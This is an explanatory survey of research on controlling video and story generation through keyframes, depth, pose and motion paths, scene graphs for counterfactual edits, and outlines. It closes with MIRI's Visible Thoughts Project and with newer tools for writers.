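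The denominator is the gap between the result from the caption alone and a perfect match, and the numerator is how much of that gap the extra information closed. A closure of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means the extra information made no difference, and a negative value means it made the result worse.

The appearance score compares the content of corresponding frames, and the motion score compares how each point in the picture moves in the target and in the output. The motion score divides the difference between the two movements by the sum of their lengths and subtracts the result from 1. If the dog moves 10 pixels in the target and 5 pixels in the same direction in the output, the score is 1 − 5/15, or 0.67. If the dog in the output stands still, the score is 0.

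The table shows the closure in percent. The figures for pose cover only the 105 clips with a visible person.

| Added to the caption | Appearance | Colour | All motion | Camera motion | Object motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First frame | 53 | 55 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| First and last frames | 73 | 68 | 29 | 28 | 18 |
| Three keyframes | 83 | 76 | 45 | 46 | 32 |
| Pose video | 19 | 6 | 49 | 52 | 33 |
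| Depth video | 50 | 7 | 73 | 75 | 55 |
| Depth video and first frame | 78 | 61 | 76 | 77 | 62 |

With the caption alone, appearance similarity averaged 0.53. The first frame closed 53% of the remaining 0.47 gap, which raises similarity to about 0.78. Motion agreement started at 0.18, and the first frame closed only 8% of the remaining 0.82 gap, which raises agreement to about 0.25. A depth video would raise motion agreement to about 0.78. These scores are approximate because the researchers calculated the share of the gap closed for each clip before averaging.

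Keyframes therefore determine most of how a clip looks but much less of how it moves. Even three correct keyframes in a clip of five seconds or less closed less than half of the motion gap. A depth video, by contrast, determines shapes and movement but hardly any colour, so the woman's coat could come out red, green or blue.

The first frame showed the same pattern on a larger set of 954 clips, closing 55% of the appearance gap and 9% of the motion gap. The pattern also held for a second model with four times as many parameters, at 51% and 13%. But the second model accepts only text and a first frame, so the other rows of the table come from a single small model. A stronger commercial model would probably get more of the movement right, because it would better predict how dogs approach strangers, but two pictures still wouldn't determine whether this dog should hesitate.

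The test also has only one right answer for each clip, which the researchers knew in advance. A user who would accept any natural movement loses less than the figures suggest, because a natural walk gets a lower motion score if it differs from the target. The scores do roughly reflect what people see. When ten raters compared 128 pairs of outputs with their targets, the majority agreed with the overall score on 80% of the pairs where they had a preference.

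### Better plans and more keyframes

The researchers also tried replacing the caption with a structured plan that listed the scene, the subjects, the camera's movement, the style, and two to five events with start and end times. The model did slightly worse with the plan than with the caption, even though the plan seems better suited to timing a dog's hesitation. The closure was −11% for appearance, −5% for motion and −12% for camera motion. The larger model also did worse with the plan. The plan and the caption described much the same content, so organizing it into fields brought no benefit.

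For still images, *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) found the opposite. In a test of how well an image model could reproduce a single picture, longer plain captions made almost no difference, while adding fields to a structured prompt improved the result. The results may differ because a model has to be trained on structured prompts to use them well. A structured plan may also be easier for a person to check and edit, which the ladder didn't measure.

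Training also affects how well a model follows plain text. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), researchers trained Wan2.2 further on videos with more precise captions. The model then followed written camera instructions better, including those for a dolly zoom, in which the camera moves one way while the lens zooms the other.

Rewriting the prompt without more training helped little. In *Beyond Prompt Imitation*, a language model twice compared the output with the target and rewrote the prompt. The best of the three videos closed 8.0% of the overall gap. The best of three videos from the unchanged caption closed 7.3%, so most of the gain came from having several tries, as it did in the image experiments by Vafa and colleagues.

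Adding keyframes raises closure on average but lowers it on some clips. The researchers followed each clip from the caption alone to one, two and three keyframes, and checked whether closure fell by more than five percentage points at any step. It did on 3 to 8% of clips for appearance and similar measures, and on 30 to 45% for the three motion measures.

The added keyframes were correct, so they did not cause the setbacks. According to the paper, the model chooses its own path between fixed frames. For example, if a new keyframe shows the dog halfway across the platform, the model might slide the dog through that point at a constant speed when the user wanted it to stop there. Some of the setbacks may be chance, since the researchers used one random seed for these results. But setbacks were much rarer with depth, which specifies the path. When the researchers added a depth video and then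 the first frame, motion closure did not fall on about 95% of clips.

Trying an extra keyframe of the dog standing still is therefore reasonable, but the user needs to watch the result. Two identical keyframes a second apart might work better, since K2V keeps a scene still by repeating a picture.

### Controlling a gesture or a camera move

In the film about the dog, each six-second stretch has a keyframe at both ends, so the table's row for first and last frames is the closest match. By that measure, a user who approves the storyboard has decided most of the film's look but less than a third of its movement. Leakage therefore matters more for movement than for appearance.

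A slider for the amount of motion wouldn't solve this. In *Rebalancing Reference Frame Dominance to Improve Motion in Image-to-Video Models*, the best setting made the model's attention most like that of its text-only version. In the ladder, a model given only text left nearly all of the target's motion to be recovered.

For a gesture, such as the woman reaching out her hand, the user could supply poses. In the ladder, a pose video closed slightly more of the motion gap than three keyframes did, with half as much data. In *Controllable Human-centric Keyframe Interpolation with Generative Prior*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave a model two keyframes from a video of a person, plus the person's true poses in between. Adding the poses improved the match with the real video from 19.5 to 22.3 decibels, so the squared error in the pixels fell by almost half.

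When software estimated the poses by interpolating between the two keyframes, the match was 19.3 decibels, no better than with keyframes alone. The benefit came from new information about the movement, so a tool that fills in the poses itself may give the user another step to inspect without bringing the film closer to what she wants.

Pose control also works less well in complicated scenes. *What Are You Doing?* (Bugliarello, Arnab and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 1,544 videos of people. The models followed the poses less closely when there were several people, a moving camera or fast action. One model tended to leave out animals, which would be a serious problem for this film. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. At that time, no closed commercial model accepted poses or depth maps directly.

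The user can draw a path for the dog, even though it has no human skeleton. *Framer* (2024) describes a tool that takes a start frame, an end frame and a few such paths, because two frames leave the movement ambiguous, especially when they differ greatly. A path gives a position for every frame, so it can include a pause. If the position stays the same for a second, the dog should stay in place for that second.

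*Wan-Move* (2025) shows roughly how much a single path controls. The model copies the first picture's features at the start of the path to each later position along it. Without a path, points in the video ended up an average of 12.4 pixels from their correct positions. One path reduced this to 2.6 pixels, and 1,024 paths reduced it to 1.1. But the match for the whole picture stayed at about 18 decibels with one path and reached 21.9 only with 1,024. A single path can steer the dog's approach while leaving its tail, the woman and the background to the model. The model can also lose control of a point that stays hidden for a long time, for example if the dog walks behind a bench.

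Paths become confusing when the camera moves. If the camera pans right, a dog standing still slides left across the picture, so the user has to draw a moving path to keep it still. *MoRight* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) solves this by letting the user draw the path as if the camera were fixed and choose the camera's movement separately. The model generates a fixed-camera version alongside the final video, which takes its object motion from that version. Without the fixed-camera version, the error in object motion on cooking videos rose from 4.3 to 14.3 pixels. Eleven participants chose this method as the most controllable in 54% of comparisons, against 25% and 19% for two earlier methods.

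The same model can work out some consequences of a movement, such as how a cloth moves when the user draws the path of the hand pulling it. This saves the user from drawing every object, which Liu and colleagues call impractical, but it also leaves some decisions to the model, such as how the dog reacts when the user draws only the woman's hand. The model also makes mistakes, such as adding an extra hand or making a ball disappear.

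When only the camera moves, the user can choose its route and have software produce the hundreds of motion paths that result. *Motion Prompting* (2024) describes a method that estimates the depth of the first picture, turns the picture into a cloud of points, and calculates where each point would appear as a virtual camera moves. The method can also copy the movement from another video.

A depth video would fix both the camera and the action, but painting one frame by frame would be too laborious. The user could act out the scene with a friend's dog, film it on a phone and let software estimate the depth. She could also render the depth from a rough 3D scene, which some filmmakers already use for planning. To change the length of the dog's pause, she would have to film again, edit the footage or adjust the 3D animation, all of which take more effort than changing a sentence.

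Depth also misses movement that changes a surface without changing its distance from the camera. On clips of heating, melting and similar effects, depth videos closed only 37% of the motion gap, compared with more than 80% on clips of people interacting. In one example from *Beyond Prompt Imitation*, the depth video omitted the vapour rising from a heated flask. If the user wanted steam drifting across the railway platform, she would have to ask for it in the prompt or show it in a keyframe, and the model would determine how it moved.

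## What else changes when one keyframe is changed?

Suppose the user likes most of her film but wants the woman in it to carry an umbrella when she boards the train. The user adds one to the fourth keyframe, and the system regenerates the video. The umbrella should also appear in the shots before and after, while the dog, the platform and the light should stay as they were. Current systems often change things the user wanted to keep and fail to make the changes that should follow from the edit.

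### Why an edit spreads

In *Causal Dioramas*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated two videos from the same starting noise. Their prompts differed in one word, which changed the number that gold foil balloons should spell from 2026 to 2027. The new number appeared, but the sofa and the balloons on the ground also changed.

Fixing the noise removes one source of difference, but the generator has no separate input for each object. At every denoising step, the network uses the whole prompt to predict the whole clip. One changed word can therefore alter the prediction everywhere, and the next step starts from the altered result. The first step largely sets the layout and the big movements. *Versatile Editing of Video Content, Actions, and Dynamics without Training* (2026) shows this with three edits of one video, made with different noise in the first step and identical noise in all the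 others. The edits differ in their broad layout and movement.

Small changes can leave a picture's layout mostly intact. *OSVE* (2026) describes making pairs of pictures from the same noise, with random variation added to the encoded prompt of the second. When the variation was small, the layout stayed nearly the same and mainly the appearance changed.

Editing a keyframe can go wrong in similar ways to editing a prompt, although it seems more local. According to *StoryBlender* (2026), changing one element of a 2D storyboard, such as the camera angle, typically means redrawing the whole picture, which often removes details the user had already accepted. The edit must then carry over to the video. *EditDistill* (2026) describes a method that applies a first-frame edit to the rest of a clip. Highly localized edits can slightly affect nearby regions, and the method does worse when large movements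 or scene changes make the first frame a poor guide to later ones.

Rendering each shot separately, as STAGE does, keeps the edit local, but the woman may then step onto the train with an umbrella she didn't have on the platform. STAGE's start and end frames give the user two pictures to correct at every cut. The survey *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026) lists similar effects elsewhere in production: a new reference picture for a character can alter every shot that uses it, a different take can force the editor to recut, and new timing in the cut can put the sound out of sync.

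Drawing the whole storyboard together makes the pictures match better. *DreamShot* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that image models often confuse characters or change the scene from one shot to the next. It instead generates the storyboard with a video model whose attention connects all the shots, so changing one shot can also change the others. In another mode, the model takes finished shots as fixed references and generates only the ones that follow. The user could then keep her first three pictures and redraw the last three, but she would lose the old versions of the fifth and sixth.

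Sometimes changing one keyframe means that earlier ones must change too. The umbrella should be in the woman's hand, or at least in her bag, from the first shot in which she appears. A system that only updates what comes after the edited keyframe would not correct the earlier shots.

### How faults reach the film

*CANVAS* (Mondal, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a storyboard system that plans for such cases. A language model first writes a timeline for every character, place and important object. In a story about a museum theft, the timeline for a golden artifact lists it as inside its display case, then carried by the thief, then missing. If a later shot needs a fireplace, the planner can put one in the background of the first shot. An image model then draws the shots in order, using stored pictures of the characters and places, and another model checks several candidates for each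 shot against the plan.

The researchers made storyboards with CANVAS and four other systems, then gave the keyframes to the same video model, Veo 3.1, with identical prompts, so only the storyboards differed. Veo made a clip from each keyframe, and the clips together formed videos of about a minute and a half. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the CANVAS videos 4.0 for character consistency and the others between 1.0 and 2.2. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, CANVAS again scored 4.0, and three of the other systems scored between 1.0 and 2.5.

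Veo started each clip from one picture, so it could not detect that the woman's face had changed since the previous shot. The better storyboard gave CANVAS no clear advantage in obeying physical laws, where it scored 3.8 and the other four ranged from 3.5 to 4.4, because a storyboard with consistent faces contains little information about how things should fall or collide. No people rated these videos, but fifteen annotators compared the storyboards and preferred CANVAS to its strongest rival in 68.3% of comparisons.

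An object timeline could help catch the collar missing from the fifth keyframe in the film about the dog. If the timeline recorded that the dog wears a collar throughout, the system could check the picture against that record. When Mondal and colleagues switched off updates to objects' states, the score for object consistency fell from 4.73 to 3.76 out of 5. But the plan can also be wrong, and later shots draw on a memory that includes accepted pictures. If the checker overlooks a missing collar once, the system may copy the bare neck into every later shot.

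Physically wrong keyframes cause similar problems. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Plausible Video Generation via Visual-Semantic Chain-of-Events Conditioning*, break a process such as melting into a chain of events. An image editor makes a keyframe for the state after each event by changing the previous keyframe. The system blends between neighbouring keyframes and adds the resulting changes to the video with increasing strength as it generates it. When the researchers inserted a keyframe of a broken candle into a video of one melting, the break spread to the frames that followed. With a correct keyframe, the candle melted gradually.

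That is a single example, but their other tests support the same conclusion. On PhyGenBench, a set of 160 descriptions of physical events, the full system scored 72.5%, compared with 66.9% without keyframes. With keyframes from InstructPix2Pix, an older and weaker image editor, it scored 64.8%, slightly worse than with none. The largest loss was on thermal events such as heating and melting, where the score fell from 75.6% without keyframes to 64.4% with the weak ones. On optics, the weak keyframes raised the score by two points.

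The more strongly a keyframe determines the film, the more damage a mistake in it can do. A generator that follows keyframes only loosely might have corrected the candle, but it might equally have removed the dog's hesitation, which was not a mistake.

### Editing a graph instead of a picture

Shen and colleagues try to limit an edit to the things that should change. Their system builds a graph of the video's contents, which they call concepts, as an intermediate step between the prompt and the video. Every person, animal or object has its own entry with a description, a size, a path through the scene and a reference picture. Other entries describe interactions: who does what to whom and when. The camera, background and style have one entry each, and a text entry holds anything that doesn't fit elsewhere. The graph also records dependencies as arrows from one entry to another, each with a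 short reason.

The system makes a video in five steps:

1. An agent built on the language model Claude Opus 5.5 turns the prompt into a graph and writes a list of requirements, such as "the dog moves from left to right".
2. An image model draws a reference picture for every object and one of the empty background.
3. Ordinary code replaces each object with a simple 3D shape, moves the shapes along their paths, and renders depth maps and labelled outlines for every frame. A rule-based checker tests the requirements on this rough version, and the agent corrects the graph until they all hold.
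4. The code fills the descriptions into a fixed caption template, and the video model generates a first frame from the caption, the rough version and the reference pictures.
5. The video model, MiniMax H3, generates the video from all of these inputs and a recorded sample of starting noise.

The third and fourth steps use the same procedure for every video, so a change to the graph always reaches the generator in the same way. The graph somewhat resembles a concept bottleneck, but the generator still fills in much that the graph leaves open, such as what the dog's ears do when it hesitates, which a simple 3D shape doesn't show.

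To revise a video, the user types an instruction. The agent turns it into the smallest set of changes to the graph, then follows the arrows and updates whatever depends on those changes. All other entries keep their values. If the original video is f(G, ε), where G is the graph and ε is the noise, the revised video is f(G′, ε), with an edited graph and the same noise. The researchers call this a counterfactual because it is meant to show what the video would have been if one thing had been different.

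### Turning a pass into a shot

One of their examples changes a pass to a shot in a video of a ball game. Suppose the scene's graph contains two players, a ball, a goal and an interaction, "the first player passes to the second". The agent changes the interaction to "shoots at the goal". The ball's path depends on the interaction, so it now has to end at the goal. The second player's path also depends on it, because that player no longer has a ball to receive. The players' clothes, the crowd and the weather don't depend on the interaction, so those entries stay the same.

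The code then renders the shapes again with the ball on its new path and changes the matching words in the caption. If the video starts before the ball leaves the first player, the opening frame can stay. If the agent had not recorded the arrow to the second player, that player might still run to collect a ball that was going somewhere else.

If the system made the video itself, it already has the graph and noise. The ball game was a real video, so the system first had to infer both. Software detects the objects, estimates their distance and tracks the camera, and the agent fits a graph to the results. To recover noise, the system draws a straight path from a random sample ε to the real clip, using the same mixing formula as in training. At every step, it records the difference between the move this path requires and the move the generator would make. If the generator would lower some value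 by 0.04 and the path requires a fall of 0.06, the system stores −0.02. After the edit, it starts from the same ε and adds the same corrections to the generator's new moves. With no edit, this returns the original compressed clip exactly. Any difference in the new clip must therefore come from the edit, though some of it may be unwanted.

### What the graph improves

The main test uses *CoVEBench* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 416 videos and 626 instructions, which average about three changes each. An edit counts towards compliance only if the system carried it out and the result looks natural. For preservation, a language model rates how well everything else survived, and the benchmark converts the rating to a score out of 100. In a check on 100 cases, the model agreed with people on over 93% of the objective questions.

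In revisions of generated videos, Shen and colleagues' graph-based system scored 79.5 for compliance, while the best of four rival editors scored 32.3. This comparison overstates the graph's benefit, because the rivals received only the finished video and used other generators. On real videos, where the researchers compared more systems, the full system scored 79.8 and the best rival scored 65.3.

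Their comparisons with the same generator, MiniMax H3, say more about what the graph does:

| Version | Compliance, generated videos | Preservation, generated videos | Compliance, real videos | Preservation, real videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator edits the video directly | 40.9 | 97.1 | 62.0 | 91.4 |
| Edited description, same noise, no graph | 77.4 | 75.0 | 78.0 | 55.5 |
| Full system | 79.5 | 95.3 | 79.8 | 93.5 |
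| Graph without dependencies | not tested | not tested | 68.9 | 93.6 |
| Graph with new noise | not tested | not tested | 73.2 | 88.9 |

Replacing the graph with an edited text description reduces compliance by only 2.1 points on generated videos and by 1.8 points, to 78.0, on real ones. Preservation falls much more, by 20.3 points on generated videos and 38.0 on real ones. The graph therefore mainly helps keep the rest of the video unchanged, while most of the lead in compliance comes from a strong generator working from a rewritten description.

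A system can score high on preservation by changing very little, which probably explains the 97.1 for direct editing. A stricter test on real videos counted only results that completed every requested edit and scored at least 90 for preservation. The full system passed 47.6% of the time, direct editing 29.1%, and the version without a graph 8.5%.

Removing only the dependencies has a different effect from removing the whole graph. Compliance on real videos drops by 10.9 points, to below the score with no graph, while preservation stays the same. A generator working from text alone can adapt the whole scene to a new event, whereas a graph with outdated entries pulls the video back towards the old event. For example, the graph may still include an interaction with a person whom the edit has removed.

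On real videos, keeping the same noise without the graph gave a preservation score of only 55.5, while using the graph with new noise gave 88.9. But the version without a graph also lacked the first frame, the reference pictures and the depth maps. In the oracle control ladder, a first frame and a depth video together closed about three quarters of the gap to the target in both appearance and motion. Some of the gain in preservation may therefore come from those inputs, which a pipeline could supply without any graph of concepts. The researchers did not test them separately.

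### Who reads the graph

In the published system, the user types an instruction and the Claude agent does all the editing. The 42 people in its user study preferred the system's finished videos to those of six rivals, but they did not read or change a graph. The scores therefore measure how well an agent edits with this intermediate step.

A user could in principle edit it directly. The dog's hesitation would be easy to express as a pause in its path, but the user would also have to make sense of coordinates, headings and fields of view. The dependencies would be harder still, because a scene with twelve entries has 132 possible arrows, and the agent may have left out the one that matters. The short reasons might help the user judge the arrows that are there, but they don't help in finding a missing one.

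The rough version with moving 3D shapes would make a better checkpoint because it shows whether the dog stops. The user could check this before the system spends about three minutes on eight graphics processors making a five-second clip. At present, only the rule-based checker inspects the rough version, using requirements that the agent wrote, so a pause missing from those requirements would go unchecked.

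Other tools do show people the structure. For *CraftTrace*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first showed six filmmakers a graph of how a video had been made. Five expected one edit to update every relevant part of the video. But they did not all want the whole graph. One wanted to explore storylines without shot-level details, and another wanted a separate workspace for characters. CraftTrace therefore offers four views of the same structure. Users can edit both the elements and the relationships between them, and an agent updates the shots to match.

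A tool could also show only what an edit affects. *Cinematize from Unreal* (2026), which describes a system for making films in a 3D engine, sorts edits by what else the software must recheck. A new surface material usually doesn't affect shapes or timing, while a new animation may not match the distance the character travels. In the umbrella example, such a tool could list the shots where the woman appears and let the user choose which to update.

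## Do visible outlines give writers more control over generated stories?

An outline plays roughly the same part in a story as a storyboard does in a film. It takes a minute or two to read, and the writer can change it before the model writes any prose. Because the plan and the result are both text, an outline can specify things that a still picture can't, such as "the dog stops halfway across the platform". The writer gains control only if the story then includes the dog's pause roughly as she imagined it.

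### Editing the plan or the prose

*Plan, Write, and Revise* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Feng and Peng, 2019) tested an early system that turned a topic into a storyline made up of short phrases, then expanded that into a story. Its small neural networks are long out of date, but the experiment is still useful because it gave some people access to the storyline, some to the story and some to both.

The researchers recruited 30 online workers for each version of the system and gave them five minutes to write about a set topic. Three groups edited the storyline, the text or both. Another group alternated sentences with the machine, and another could only choose between models and adjust how varied the output was. The workers rated their own stories from 1 to 5, and a separate set of workers rated them independently.

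| What the writer could do | Writer's rating of the story | Independent rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (machine only) | none | 2.34 |
| Choose a model and adjust variety | 2.90 | 2.50 |
| Edit the storyline | 3.36 | 3.21 |
| Edit the text | 3.17 | 3.70 |
| Edit both | 3.55 | 3.54 |
| Take turns with the machine | 3.38 | 3.55 |

Every kind of participation improved on the machine working alone, but editing the storyline helped much less than editing the text. The storyline-only group was also the least willing to use the system again, and many in it were frustrated that they couldn't reliably guide the model. The generator usually worked the storyline's phrases into the story in order, but nothing forced it to, and it often left out unusual ones. This is a serious fault in a creative tool because those may be the phrases the writer cares about most.

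Access to the storyline also brought no visible benefit to people who could already edit the text. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that the text-only group may have done better because they had only one model to learn in the time available. But writers who could edit both rated their own stories highest, while the text-only group gave theirs the second-lowest ratings. Having more to edit may have raised writers' opinions of their work without raising readers' opinions. Neither the writers' nor the readers' ratings measure control directly, because nobody recorded what the writers had meant to write.

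Another group with full access was told to focus on cause and effect and the order of events. Their average satisfaction was 4.30, compared with 3.76 for the ordinary full-access group, but readers rated their stories only slightly higher on cause and effect and the order of events, at 3.98 compared with 3.83.

### Making a model keep to its outline

In *DOC* (Detailed Outline Control), Yang, Klein and colleagues (2022) tried to make a language model follow its plan. They started from Re³, an earlier system that wrote stories of over 2,000 words from a three-point outline but often left out parts of that outline. DOC uses a longer outline and enforces it while the model writes.

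DOC builds its outline by expanding each top-level point into smaller events, usually two or three, and then expanding each of those again. "The woman wins the dog's trust" might become "she kneels and holds out her hand" and "the dog hesitates, then comes to her". For each new event, a language model generates several candidates, and software discards the repetitive ones. The software chooses the first event under a point by how closely it matches that point, and later events by how well they fit the order of the plot. DOC also lists the setting and characters for each event. It then writes a passage for every event at the lowest level, producing stories that average about 3,500 words.

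A second, much smaller model enforces the outline. As the main model chooses each token, the small model estimates whether the passage so far matches the planned event. If T is the text so far, E is the event and w is a possible next token, the score for w is

log p(w | T) + λ·log q(E | T, w),

where p is the main model's probability for the token and q is the small model's estimate of a match once the token has been added. The number λ sets the strength of control.

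Suppose the main model gives "trotted" a probability of 0.6 and "paused" 0.2, while the small model gives them match probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. With λ at 0, "trotted" is three times as likely as "paused". With λ at 1, the products of the two models' probabilities are 0.12 and 0.16, so "paused" is slightly ahead. With λ at 2, "paused" is more than five times as likely as "trotted".

A high λ keeps the story close to the outline but makes the prose narrow and repetitive. DOC therefore starts each event with λ at 0 and raises it with each new passage until the event seems complete. The researchers also trained the small model on passages that begin with the right event and then switch to text from elsewhere in the same story, so that it would detect prose that drifts from the outline.

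### Which outline gave writers more control?

Yang and colleagues compared DOC with Re³ in 20 interactive runs. The participant wrote a premise, received a short outline and had up to five minutes to edit it. DOC then added two more levels of detail, with up to five minutes of editing after each. For Re³, the participant spent the extra ten minutes on the short outline. Both systems then wrote a story from the edited plan.

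When asked which workflow gave them more control, participants chose DOC in 80% of responses and Re³ in 5%, and the rest had no preference. They also compared individual passages, and said DOC followed their original intentions better 80% of the time, against 17% for Re³. The question about intentions comes close to measuring control because participants judged the passages against what they themselves had wanted.

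Both systems used outlines, so the study did not compare writing with and without one. It also changed the amount of detail and the strength of enforcement together. In separate tests on stories written without human help, Yang and colleagues removed one feature at a time. Readers judged 65% of the full system's passages faithful to the top-level outline, compared with 41% when the model had only the short outline. In the test of enforcement, the figures were 74% with the small model and 52% without it. Both detail and enforcement therefore seem to matter. A longer outline gives the writer more decisions to make, and enforcement makes the story more likely to follow them.

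### How many planned events reach the story

Even with enforcement, DOC left out much of its detailed outline. An annotator checked whether each lowest-level event happened in its corresponding passage or an adjacent one. Only 58.5% did, compared with 37.8% without the small model. Some events were too vague or didn't suit the story by the time the model reached them, and in other cases the control may have been too weak.

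These figures come from a 2022 system whose main model could process only 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than its stories contained. Current models can process an outline and a long story together and follow instructions much better, so they would probably omit far fewer events.

Small omissions still add up in a long work. If each event in a 20-event outline has a 95% chance of appearing in the story, independently of the others, the story will lose one event on average, and all 20 will appear only 36% of the time. At 99%, all 20 will appear 82% of the time. A novel might need an outline of 100 events, and at 99% all of them would appear only 37% of the time.

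Counting how many outlined events appear in a story also sets a low standard. A story could pass by mentioning that "the dog hesitated" in half a sentence when the writer had imagined a page of suspense. The writer could add length or mood to the outline, but the more she specifies, the closer she comes to drafting the scene herself.

### Layers that writers can and can't see

Scripts suit this approach because they already have a conventional structure. *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models* (2022) describes Dramatron, a tool that expands a log line (a one- or two-sentence summary of the story) into characters, plot beats, locations and dialogue. It generates these in layers, using earlier layers to produce later ones. Its developers interviewed 15 theatre and film professionals who had used it, and a creative team performed scripts written with it at a theatre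 festival.

Dramatron's layers helped keep a long script coherent, but they also had drawbacks. *NarrativeLoom* (Ma, Zha and colleagues, 2026) includes Dramatron's evaluation among the studies in which industry professionals found AI-assisted stories predictable and clichéd. It also cites the Dramatron researchers' argument that a rigid structure conflicts with the way writing develops as the writer works. A playwright who realises in the third scene that a different character should be the hero needs to rework the plan, which is awkward in a tool that only passes decisions from the plan down to the script.

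Writers can also be unable to see the steps that follow a visible plan. *SARD* (Radwan, Abdulbagi and colleagues, 2024) gave five graduate students a week to plan a story on a visual storyboard, linking characters with actions and relationships. GPT-4 then wrote the chapters. Some students felt that the result didn't express what they had in mind, despite their planning, and some thought that hiding the prompts limited their control.

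SARD also summarised each finished chapter and used the summary to write the next one, but it didn't show writers the summaries. If a summary left out the dog's fear of trains, the next chapter could contradict that detail, and the writer would see nothing wrong on her storyboard. Radwan and colleagues suggest showing the summaries, mainly to help writers keep track of the story. One student had lost track of the overall story as she added more characters and events.

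### The Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, proposed making far more of a story's planning visible. MIRI (2021) offered prizes for a collection of text adventures in which the author also wrote down the thoughts behind every step. In these games, a player types an action and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. The collection was meant to train a language model to write out similar thoughts before each piece of story.

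In MIRI's example, a new student at a magical academy hears a shout. According to the thoughts, it came from Morven, a fire mage who has just found a zombie and is about to attack it. The player learns only that a friend recognises Morven's voice and hopes that the academy isn't on fire. An operator who could read the thoughts would know about the zombie in advance, and could change the thought to make the shout a prank.

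MIRI set two practical tests for such a model. An untrained observer who read the thoughts should be able to predict how the story would develop in the short term, and someone who disliked a development should be able to change the story in a controllable way by editing the thoughts. MIRI hoped to learn whether AI systems could think through steps that people can read, which many proposals for AI safety rely on. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for those proposals but wanted evidence.

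The project assumed that skilled authors could record their thoughts while writing, and that a model trained to imitate such thoughts would use them to write the story. Critics doubted the second assumption because a model could predict the thoughts by one method and the story by another, so the thoughts would reveal little about how it produced the story. Defenders replied that the model would write the thoughts first, so the story could depend on them, and that editing a thought would show whether the story depended on it. Researchers later tested chains of thought this way.

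The proposed training did not rule out the critics' problem. One mode of the model would write a thought based on the story so far, and a second would use both to write the next part of the story. The second mode could therefore ignore a new thought and continue from the earlier text alone, much as a video generator can take information from the prompt instead of the keyframes.

Two people writing a sample adventure checked their written thoughts by taking turns, so that neither wrote both a thought and the passage that followed it. If a thought left out something important, the other writer noticed at once. The makers of an outline tool could use the same test by giving the outline to a second writer and comparing the resulting scene with what the first writer had in mind.

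The collection was also expensive to produce. MIRI wanted about 100 adventures of 1,000 steps each, with roughly 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of story per step. That came to 30 million words, or an estimated 20 years of work for one author. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten adventures and $1 million for the next hundred. Critics said the pay was low for skilled writers and models of the time could process only a tiny part of such a long text. They recommended many shorter stories instead. Supporters of the longer format thought a coherent story would be harder to fit into 100 steps than into 1,000.

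By January 2022, one team had submitted a partial adventure of 266 steps that met the quality standard. That month, other researchers showed that a suitable prompt could get large language models to write out their reasoning, without a specially collected set of thoughts. MIRI stopped recruiting writers in October 2023 and closed the project in May 2024. MIRI said in its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that its hopes for the dataset hadn't worked out and that the field had moved on. The project therefore never answered its question about steering a story through its thoughts.

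### Newer tools for writers

Several recent tools let writers work with smaller pieces of a plan instead of a complete outline. In NarrativeLoom, ten AI personas, such as a mystery writer and a romance writer, each propose the next story beat. A beat lists the setting, the characters and three to five events. The writer picks one, edits it if she likes, and has the system expand it into 800 to 1,000 words, which she can also edit before choosing the next beat.

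Ma and colleagues had each participant spend 20 minutes with NarrativeLoom and 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot, both running on GPT-4o. Experts chose the NarrativeLoom story in 38 of 40 comparisons. Participants also rated NarrativeLoom higher for the variety of possibilities it offered (4.08 out of 5, compared with 3.66). Their ratings of how well each system responded to their preferences and creative direction were closer, at 4.10 for NarrativeLoom and 3.98 for the chatbot, a difference that could easily be chance. The study provides strong evidence that NarrativeLoom led to better stories, but little evidence that it gave writers more control.

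The comparison also favoured NarrativeLoom in some ways. Its stories averaged 3,800 words, twice as long as the chatbot's, which gave them more room for the details and character development that the experts praised. Ma and colleagues analysed only 50 of the 94 people who passed a comprehension test, excluding those who had spent less than 20 minutes with the systems or had completed fewer than two beats in NarrativeLoom. The rule about beats applied only to NarrativeLoom, so it may have removed people who had trouble with that tool.

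One participant thought the chatbot was better for someone "who knows their rough story already" and NarrativeLoom was better for someone still looking for a story. If that is generally true, choosing among beats mainly helps writers decide what story to tell, and a chatbot may be just as good for writing a story they already have in mind.

*Vistoria* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that puts passages of text and matching pictures on a canvas, where changing one also changes the other. For example, if the writer applies a sad filter to a picture of a girl, the system rewrites the text in the same mood. Twelve writers each wrote one story of 300 to 500 words with Vistoria and another in a plain text editor with GPT-4o. Nine said they felt more agency with Vistoria, partly because they had to supply more of the ideas themselves.

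That extra work was also a drawback. On a seven-point scale, mental demand averaged 5.2 with Vistoria and 3.2 with the text editor, and frustration averaged 2.8 and 1.8. The writers didn't find Vistoria's results any more worth the effort than the text editor's. One writer said that once a picture appeared, he could no longer imagine the scene in other ways. A written outline avoids this problem because it can leave details open, such as the breed of a stray dog.

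*PlayWrite* (Tütüncü, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual order by letting the writer act out the story first. Wearing a mixed-reality headset, she moves small virtual characters and speaks their lines while the AI plays the other characters. The system turns the performance into story events, shown as marbles on a timeline. The writer can rearrange or remove events before a language model writes a synopsis and a screenplay.

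Thirteen writers tried PlayWrite, with no other tool for comparison. Of six aspects of creative support, they rated expressiveness highest, at 6.35, and control lowest, at 3.92. Control ratings also varied the most. Some writers complained that the AI characters spoke too early and added events they didn't want. One set out to write a horror scene and ended up with a comedy, which she enjoyed. Writers can evidently feel expressive even when the story goes somewhere they hadn't planned.

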